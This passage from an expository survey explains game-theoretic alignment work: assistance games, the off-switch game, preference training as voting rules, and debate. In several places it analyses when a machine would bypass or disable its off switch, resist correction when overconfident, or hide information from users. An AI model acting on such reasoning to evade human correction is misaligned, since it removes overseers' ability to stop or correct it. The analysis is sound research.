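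*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) describes a more exact scheme, in which each agent chooses a number and a planner knows how the numbers combine to produce a loss for the whole system. The planner pays each agent according to its effect on that loss, and the agent's payoff is this payment minus its private cost. In Grassi's example, two agents must together produce a target amount. If the target is 10, the system loss is (x₁ + x₂ − 10)², where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the agents produce. The first agent has a private cost, such as x₁², and the second has none.

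If the agents begin at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, the shortfall is 4 and the planner offers each agent 8 per extra unit. The first agent's next unit would also cost it 8, so it keeps its output the same, while the second produces more. As the shortfall shrinks, the offered price drops below the first agent's cost, and the first agent produces less. They end at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, the cheapest way to reach the target, although the planner never learned the first agent's cost.

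Grassi proves that the team's only equilibrium is the best overall outcome if agents maximise payment minus cost, the planner knows the system loss exactly, and the combined loss is smooth and strictly convex, so that it has a single lowest point. Few tasks for language-model agents meet these conditions, since a choice between two pieces of code can't be adjusted by small amounts. The planner may also lose money overall on the payments. Grassi's numerical experiments, some with millions of simulated agents, check the mathematics under these assumptions but do not test whether real AI agents would respond to such prices.

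Grassi's equilibrium is for a single round, and the paper does not analyse agents that manipulate the adjustment process, for instance by stopping early so that others do more. The pricing studies suggest that agents meeting repeatedly could have other equilibria, as the two sellers do, and some of these might suit the agents better than they suit the planner.

### Trade between people and AI agents

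Equilibrium models can also predict too little cooperation. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models people and AI agents who decide what share of their money to spend on each other's services. A person gets 1 unit of utility per dollar she spends on producing things herself and b units per dollar she spends on buying them from an AI. Money she spends on herself stays with her, but money she pays the AI comes back only if the AI buys from her.

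Even if both spend all their money on each other, she holds only half of it in the long run, so her utility per period is b/2. If b is 1.5, she gets 0.75 by trading and would get 1 by not trading. Cai and colleagues prove that an agent buys in equilibrium only if doing so at least doubles its utility per dollar. An outcome in which nobody trades is always an equilibrium.

The result is purely theoretical and assumes that every agent maximises its average utility over an endless future, never changes how it divides its spending, and gets a fixed benefit from each dollar. But an AI seller with no customers would normally cut its price, which would raise b.

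## Assistance games, which treat the human as a player

The payment schemes in the previous section allow for AI agents with their own goals. An assistance game instead assumes that the machine's only goal is to get a person what she wants, but that it doesn't know what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a common-payoff Markov game between a human and a robot. The reward depends on a parameter θ (theta), which describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the prior probability of each value.

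In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person act and works out which reward would make their behaviour optimal. If the robot adopted that reward as its own, then after watching someone make coffee it would try to get coffee for itself. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes.

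### Why the human teaches and the machine asks

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In general, two staples lead to a total value of 92 × (1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

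The human therefore benefits from teaching even without a separate reward for it. The machine has a similar reason to ask questions. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and the right result is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing is then worth 0.5 on average, while asking first is worth 1 minus the penalty for asking, so the machine should ask whenever that penalty is below 0.5.

These solutions require the human to predict how the robot will interpret her choice, and the robot to know that she is doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best result the two could get by agreeing on their policies before the human learns θ. They acknowledge that nobody can program both players, and they leave aside games with several optimal pairs of policies. In those games, a person and a machine could each follow a policy from a different optimal pair and misunderstand each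 other, as two strangers playing Hanabi can.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this approach to study when a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision. Both players receive the same payoff:

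| Machine's choice | Human presses the switch | Human lets it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the machine thinks U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. A perfectly rational human who knows U will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for the human to decide has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is worth 3 more than acting at once because the human's decision gives the machine information about U.

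Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The result requires the human's decision to be linked to U. If lightning rather than a person operated the switch, waiting would be worth between 0 and 4, and the machine would do better to act.

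Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. A machine that maximises expected payoff will therefore bypass a person who errs more often than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch.

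Real errors are less uniform. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a Boltzmann human, who rarely errs when a lot is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any pattern of errors and any beliefs about U.

### When the machine becomes certain

The limit of 0.3 in the example is the machine's own probability that the action is bad. Suppose the machine assigns a probability g of at least one half to the action being good, and the human is wrong with probability e. Acting is then worth 10 × (2g − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (g − e). Waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − g, so the human has to be wrong less often than the machine would be by acting, according to the machine's own estimate.

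| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |

As the machine learns what the person wants, it has less reason to defer to her. This does no harm if its confidence is justified. But suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to the action being good when the true figure is 0.3, and the person errs 5% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth −4 on average and waiting 2.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that a machine with wrong starting beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

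In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted was more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers need to make that uncertainty accurate, which the off-switch game assumes it already is.

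Taking up the human's attention must also reduce utility only slightly. In the first example, a loss of more than 3 per decision would make even a perfect supervisor not worth consulting. The human must also be the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

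### Wrong models of the human

A machine can misunderstand a person who makes no mistakes. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

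Suppose the person wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as though she were alone will reason that someone who wanted the second shape would have done this half the time. If it started with a probability of 0.25 for the first shape, its new probability is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The second shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If she had started with a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also makes the second shape. So she cannot get the shape she wants.

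A robot that expects the person to teach it would reason that if she wanted the second shape, she would have put her block on top, where it could not be misread, so it would take a block at the side as a clear signal for the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal equilibrium if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They argue that this robot is easier to control even if its model of the person is inaccurate. However, someone who wants the second shape and casually puts her block at the side will get the first one, so she does have to learn how the robot interprets her placements.

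### Separating preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't learn how people reason from their behaviour alone, however long it watches them. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner.

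For example, someone who always orders cake instead of fruit might like cake and choose well. She might also hate cake and always choose the worst option, or have no preference and order cake out of habit. All three explanations predict the same orders in every restaurant, so more observations won't show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual scientific response to this kind of ambiguity, doesn't help here. "Hates cake and always chooses the worst" is about as simple as "likes cake and always chooses the best", because it only reverses two signs. A realistic account of a person, with her particular biases, is more complex than the claim that she wants to do exactly what she does. This part of their argument is less formal than the first, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the accounts.

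They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation. An assistance game has such an assumption built in, since the machine must start with a model of how preferences lead to actions. If that model is Boltzmann choice, the machine can rule out the cake-hater. Assistance games are still possible under the theorem, but data alone can't show whether the assumption is right. Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the machine has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann think suitable assumptions may exist, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

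*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. The official who couldn't rank a literacy programme against a health programme has no such function for the machine to discover. The framework can accommodate some of these cases. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extended their analysis to people who can't compare some of their options. They also confirmed that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

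### When each side sees only part of the situation

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a machine has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the machine knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

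| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, so the overall average is 1. The two do better if the machine runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a machine that shares the human's goals can have a reason to act without asking her, even when she is perfectly rational.

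If the machine could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved that a machine that can communicate everything it observes can always defer without loss. But in some games, giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange only limited messages, makes the machine defer less often in optimal play.

A helpful machine may also have reasons to restrict what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found three:

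- **To pass on what it knows.** A machine that can't send messages might hide incompatible software from a list, so that the user picks a version that works.
- **To learn what she prefers.** A machine might disguise one of two similar computers as a different type, because the user's choice will then show which type she likes.
- **To prevent mistakes.** A user must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. With Boltzmann choice and β = 1, she averages 3.86 after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary.

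Free and clear communication in both directions removes the first two reasons. The third comes from the Boltzmann model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, so hiding how little is at stake improves their choices. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception because a human who knows the machine's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But a real user may not know the policy, and would then have trouble telling helpful from harmful interference.

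### AssistanceZero

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve them exactly, but researchers still worked with small games that had about ten possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies assistance games to a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The assistant can't see the plan but can also place and remove blocks. Both gain 1 point for each correct change either makes and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

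An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, hardly helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers also tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, but warned that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The program then searches possible sequences of moves, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go, using those estimates in place of the hidden plan. With the same simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

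The researchers compared eight simulated humans for use in training. Those that only maximised reward predicted real people badly and built much faster than they do. The best assistants came from training with models that combined imitation of people with planning, the same method that worked in Diplomacy. The recordings used for imitation came from only five people playing 18 games.

Laidlaw's team then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training language models. The "pretrained" assistant predicted what a person would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The "fine-tuned" assistant also learned to imitate an expert human helper. The table gives results with a simulated human.

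| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed similar ones.

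The study shows that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but it is weaker evidence that they beat other training methods. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games with an expert helper to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out full training on human preferences, the usual next step for language models, because raters would struggle to judge single actions such as a step to the left. Although the theory treats the human as a player, the training used a fixed model of the human, so the assistant learned a best response to that model rather than a joint equilibrium.

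### Work in 2026

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let both players learn. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. They found efficient learning rules whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

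The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning rules, but the human has to follow a particular algorithm that plans for both players, which few people would do. The guarantee also requires the sequence of her preferences to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose actions change what she wants later.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to language models. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden on the user.

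REVOIR also accounts for whether she could correct a mistake afterwards. In the earlier example with two equally likely meanings, suppose a question lowers the payoff by 0.2 and a correction lowers it by 0.1. Asking first yields 0.8. Guessing yields 1 if the guess is right and 0.9 if she has to correct it, which averages 0.95, so the assistant should guess.

In a test of household task planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason more, which suggests that more reasoning alone doesn't teach a model when to ask.

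Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results depend on how realistic those users were. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a simulated user so cooperative during training that any vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add, drew out the next part of the hidden request. The assistant soon learned to ask almost only vague questions, and the researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user that did not reward them.

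## Training language models on human preferences

Developers of language models usually use a simpler method than an assistance game. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to give the kind of answer people choose. They use utility theory to turn those choices into rewards.

### From comparisons to rewards

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each answer a reward r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

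P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1, so if option A's reward is 1 higher than option B's, people prefer A 73% of the time. Chess ratings use the same idea.

A neural network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. It can then score answers that nobody has compared. In the next step, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the developer trains the language model's policy π to maximise

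expected reward of π − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this training, and the penalty limits how far π can drift from it. The objective has the same form as the one for human-like planning in Diplomacy, and so does its solution:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

When λ is small, as it was for Diplodocus, even a small error in the rewards can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives

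r(y) = λ × log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from another. The developer can put the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model itself until it predicts the raters' choices. At λ = 0.1, the default value, predicting that 73% of people prefer A to B requires the model's odds of producing A rather than B to grow about 22,000-fold. The method removes a stage of training, but it still assumes that one number per answer explains people's choices.

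### Reward training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, fitting one set of rewards to their preferences ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This is because, at the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual average. The proof assumes plenty of data and a separate reward for every answer.

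Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 pairwise votes (5 against green and 2 against blue), blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2.

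The researchers trained Gemma 2, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a group. It learned to answer "red" almost every time. When they left green out of the data, it learned to answer "blue".

Choosing red can be defended, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Borda count tends to favour such compromises. Letting green decide the result is harder to defend, because green could be a slightly worse paraphrase of red, and language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the designer then has to decide which answers count as similar.

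Voters also have a reason to lie. If two of blue's supporters said they preferred green to red, blue would win with 6 votes to red's 5 and green's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can likewise influence a language model by misreporting their preferences.

A real reward model can do worse than Borda count because it scores all answers with the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model whose reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers.

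### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from poorer families. Because the data doesn't record who made each choice, the reward model treats the poorer students' choices as noise, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money.

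Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In one widely used dataset from Anthropic, some raters were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range was wide where the two instructions conflicted. Some "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, exploit this conflict. Marking down answers with uncertain scores made the preference model much less likely to favour the harmful responses. This approach still uses utilities but doesn't assume that everyone has the same one.

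### A cycle among three raters

Sometimes a group has no consistent ranking to find. Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | A | B | C |
| **Rater 2** | B | C | A |
| **Rater 3** | C | A | B |

Suppose raters prefer response A to B by 2 to 1, B to C by 2 to 1, and C to A by 2 to 1. The group's preferences form a cycle, even though each rater's are transitive. No set of rewards for the three responses can reproduce the group's preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

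Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so its average win rate is one half. The best-fitting rewards are therefore equal, and they predict a 1 to 1 split for every pair, even though every pair in the data splits 2 to 1.

Equal rewards should leave the starting model unchanged, but a small change in the rankings can break the tie. If thirty raters are split evenly among the three rankings and one switches from B-C-A to A-B-C, A's fitted reward becomes 0.13 higher than the others'. If the starting model gave each answer a third of the time and λ is 0.05, the probability of A rises from 33% to 88%. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on a cycle of three colours, the reward-trained model answered green nearly every time, although the simulated raters had no overall preference for it.

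### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. Because it doesn't give each answer its own score, it can represent a cycle. The developer then looks for the policy with the best worst-case chance of being preferred:

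the π with the highest, over all policies, of [ the lowest, over all π′, of P(π beats π′) ]

In this game, two copies of a language model each write an answer, and the copy whose answer people prefer wins. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so, as in two-player poker, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to win at least half the time on average against any opponent. In the three-rater cycle, the game is a mild form of rock-paper-scissors. A copy that always gave A would lose two times in three to one that always gave C. At equilibrium, each copy gives each answer a third of the time.

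Munos and colleagues also penalise each copy for departing from the starting model, which leaves exactly one equilibrium. Simple self-play may circle round it, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, deals with this by making the model compete against a blend of its current and starting versions. With step size η, each update is

blend(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ηλ) × π₀(y)^(ηλ)

next π(y) ∝ blend(y) × exp(η × P(y beats blend))

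They proved that, with suitable step sizes, the KL distance between the policy and the equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). As in magnetic mirror descent, the latest policy converges without averaging over earlier ones.

A program can't apply these formulas to every possible answer, so for language models the researchers used an approximation:

1. The current model writes an answer to a prompt.
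2. The blend writes another, combining the two versions' probabilities for each successive word or part of a word.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first answer.
4. Training makes the first answer more likely if this probability, after the penalty, is above one half, and less likely if it is below.

Later methods use similar self-play. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes an extension by Wu and colleagues in which each model competes against a population of others. The extension's guarantee applies to the average of the policies over time, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T.

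### Tests against reward training

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts. Their preference model agreed with human raters on about 78% of test comparisons, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They trained several language models for 10,000 steps each and used a larger one, PaLM 2, to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up. The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred each model to a model trained with rewards.

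| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Preferred to the reward-trained model |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% (starting model only) | 14.8% |

The blend clearly matters, since training against the starting model alone gave poor results. The case for Nash learning over reward training is weaker. The 59.8% is the best of several settings, and the results at 12.5%, 25% and 37.5% rise and fall by more than the sampling error of about 2 points, so differences between training runs may explain part of the gain. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either method is superior, because the two rely on different learned models. The mathematical guarantee doesn't settle the matter either, because with the penalty they used, λ = 0.008, the bound on the distance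 falls below 1 only after about 125,000 exact updates.

Raters probably agree about summaries more often than about politics or taste, so this was also a poor test of the method's main advantage. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested that advantage directly in their colour experiments, where they trained Gemma with a related self-play method. The model learned to answer "blue" in the five-person example, whether or not green was an option. When preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time. These results confirm the theory in a setting with three one-word answers.

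### What the equilibrium preserves

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning without a penalty produces a maximal lottery, the outcome of a voting rule from the 1960s. A lottery over candidates is maximal if, when we draw one candidate from it and one from any other lottery, at least as many voters on average prefer the first as prefer the second.

Maximal lotteries always choose a candidate that beats every other by majority, if there is one. Adding an exact copy of a candidate doesn't change the chances of the rest. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that if the same lottery is maximal for two groups, it is also maximal for the groups combined. But it also warns that such guarantees depend on the kind of penalty the designer adds. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however close the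 copy is to the original.

Another result is that any method that learns only from people's choices can favor the answer that benefits them less on average. Suppose the high-income students in the Pell Grant example get a utility of 0.5 from an answer about the grant and 0.6 from other advice, while the poorer students get 1 and 0.1. If 80% of students have high incomes, the answer about the grant is worth 0.6 on average and the other advice 0.5. But four in five students prefer the other advice, and their choices don't show how little they would lose if they got the answer about the grant instead.

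*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how bad such mistakes can be. It assumes that each rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. When β is large, the best policy could give people up to about β/2 times as much average utility as the policy from Nash learning. No method that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee a better ratio. For reward training, the worst-case ratio is at least about β, twice as high, and with a penalty for leaving the starting model it can be exponentially worse than for Nash learning. Collecting more comparisons from each rater may help more than changing the algorithm. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per rater reveal enough about the different types of people to pursue other goals, such as avoiding answers that please one group at another's expense.

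### What it distorts

The equilibrium can change in unexpected ways when a rater's preferences change. If one of the thirty raters in the earlier example switches from B-C-A to A-B-C, A moves from last place to first on that rater's list, but its equilibrium probability stays at 33%. B falls from 33% to 27%, and C rises from 33% to 40%. A now does better against B and loses less heavily to C, so the mixture needs more C and less B to keep A from beating it.

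Under Nash learning, an answer can even become less likely when someone ranks it higher. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) gives an example from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which people rank four answers to each prompt. When one person moved an answer up, its probability fell from 59% to 45%. The paper proves that this can't happen if λ is at least 1/8 and everyone ranks all the answers without ties. Munos and colleagues used a λ about one-sixteenth of that threshold.

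The result of Nash learning also depends on the order of the training data. Holliday and colleagues split the raters for one prompt into two groups. Training on the first group's preferences and then the second's gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reverse order gave it to another. With λ at 0.01, order could affect the result for at least 18% of the prompts, and in half of those cases it moved at least 35 percentage points of probability between answers. This could matter in practice because developers often train models in stages.

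Direct preference optimisation passes both of these tests but fails another: adding a rater who puts an answer first can lower that answer's probability, in one case from 87% to 27%. Among the prompts where a single rater could make a noticeable difference, between 14% and 20% showed this failure at λ = 0.1. The largest examples start from models that strongly favoured one answer, which magnifies small changes. When Holliday and colleagues trained real models on the data, direct preference optimisation behaved almost exactly as calculated. The Nash method usually did too, with some large exceptions.

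### Whether an equilibrium replaces the utility function

Nash learning answers one objection to utility functions, which is that a group can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. A designer who uses an equilibrium doesn't have to invent a ranking for the group.

Other objections to the reward also apply to the payoff of the game. Each copy still maximises a number, the chance that a rater prefers its answer, and the designer has still chosen how to combine people's views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers intended one. Nash learning changes that rule from Borda count to maximal lotteries, which is not neutral either.

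The new rule can still ignore minority preferences. Munos and colleagues argue that the equal mixture in a cycle reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer does. But *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the equilibrium is a single answer whenever one answer beats all the others by majority. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium is to give A every time, apart from the effect of the penalty. The chatbot would therefore still leave out the Pell Grant. Borda count sometimes does more for a minority, as it did for the two people who ranked blue last.

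A designer might prefer a model that gives each answer as often as people favour it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no game of this type can match people's preferences exactly if its payoff is a smooth function of the preference probabilities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a separate method intended to give results proportional to each group's size. However, a model that gave each answer in proportion to its support would sometimes give a false answer that a minority believes.

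Both kinds of training also need raters to choose. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that indifferent raters do no harm if they pick at random. But the official who couldn't rank a literacy programme against a health programme might also pick at random, and she would then look indifferent in the data. A preference model is no better than a reward model at distinguishing indifference from an inability to rank. An equilibrium also doesn't address the complaint that preferences are a poor substitute for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes this complaint after finding that most of 94 alignment papers never define values.

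## Debate between AI systems as a zero-sum game

Training on human preferences works only if people can tell which of two answers is better. A rater who can't follow a long proof or a large program may reward whichever answer sounds more convincing. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the rater with a second AI system that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes.

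In the simplest version, two copies of a system see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the system can learn it by self-play, as Go programs do. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to decide the point where the argument stops, rather than compare everything about the two places. This works if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

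### One path through a tree of claims

Suppose Alice says that there are 82,026 primes among the whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575, which is one too many. The judge has no time to count them. In a protocol that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If she gives the correct 43,390 for the lower half, she has to claim 38,636 for the upper half, which is again one too many. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, Alice has to give a count for each half of that range, and so on. After 20 halvings only one number is left, and Alice's claim about it is false. The judge checks that number and the additions along the way.

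Twenty choices between two branches lead to one of 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, and the judge examines only that one. A judge who picked a number at random would have about a one in a million chance of catching a single false claim, but Bob's choices lead the judge to it. Doubling the range of numbers would add only one more round.

Irving and colleagues stated the general result in terms of complexity theory. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can handle the problems in the class NP by checking one system's answer, without a debate. With two debaters and polynomially many turns, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding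 the winner of a Go position when the number of moves is limited.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, which could require unlimited computing power, and that the judge always applies its rule correctly. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### Honest and dishonest equilibria

Debate works only if an honest equilibrium exists, no dishonest equilibria exist alongside it, and training reaches the honest one. Irving and colleagues presented the last two conditions as hopes that depend on their claim about lying.

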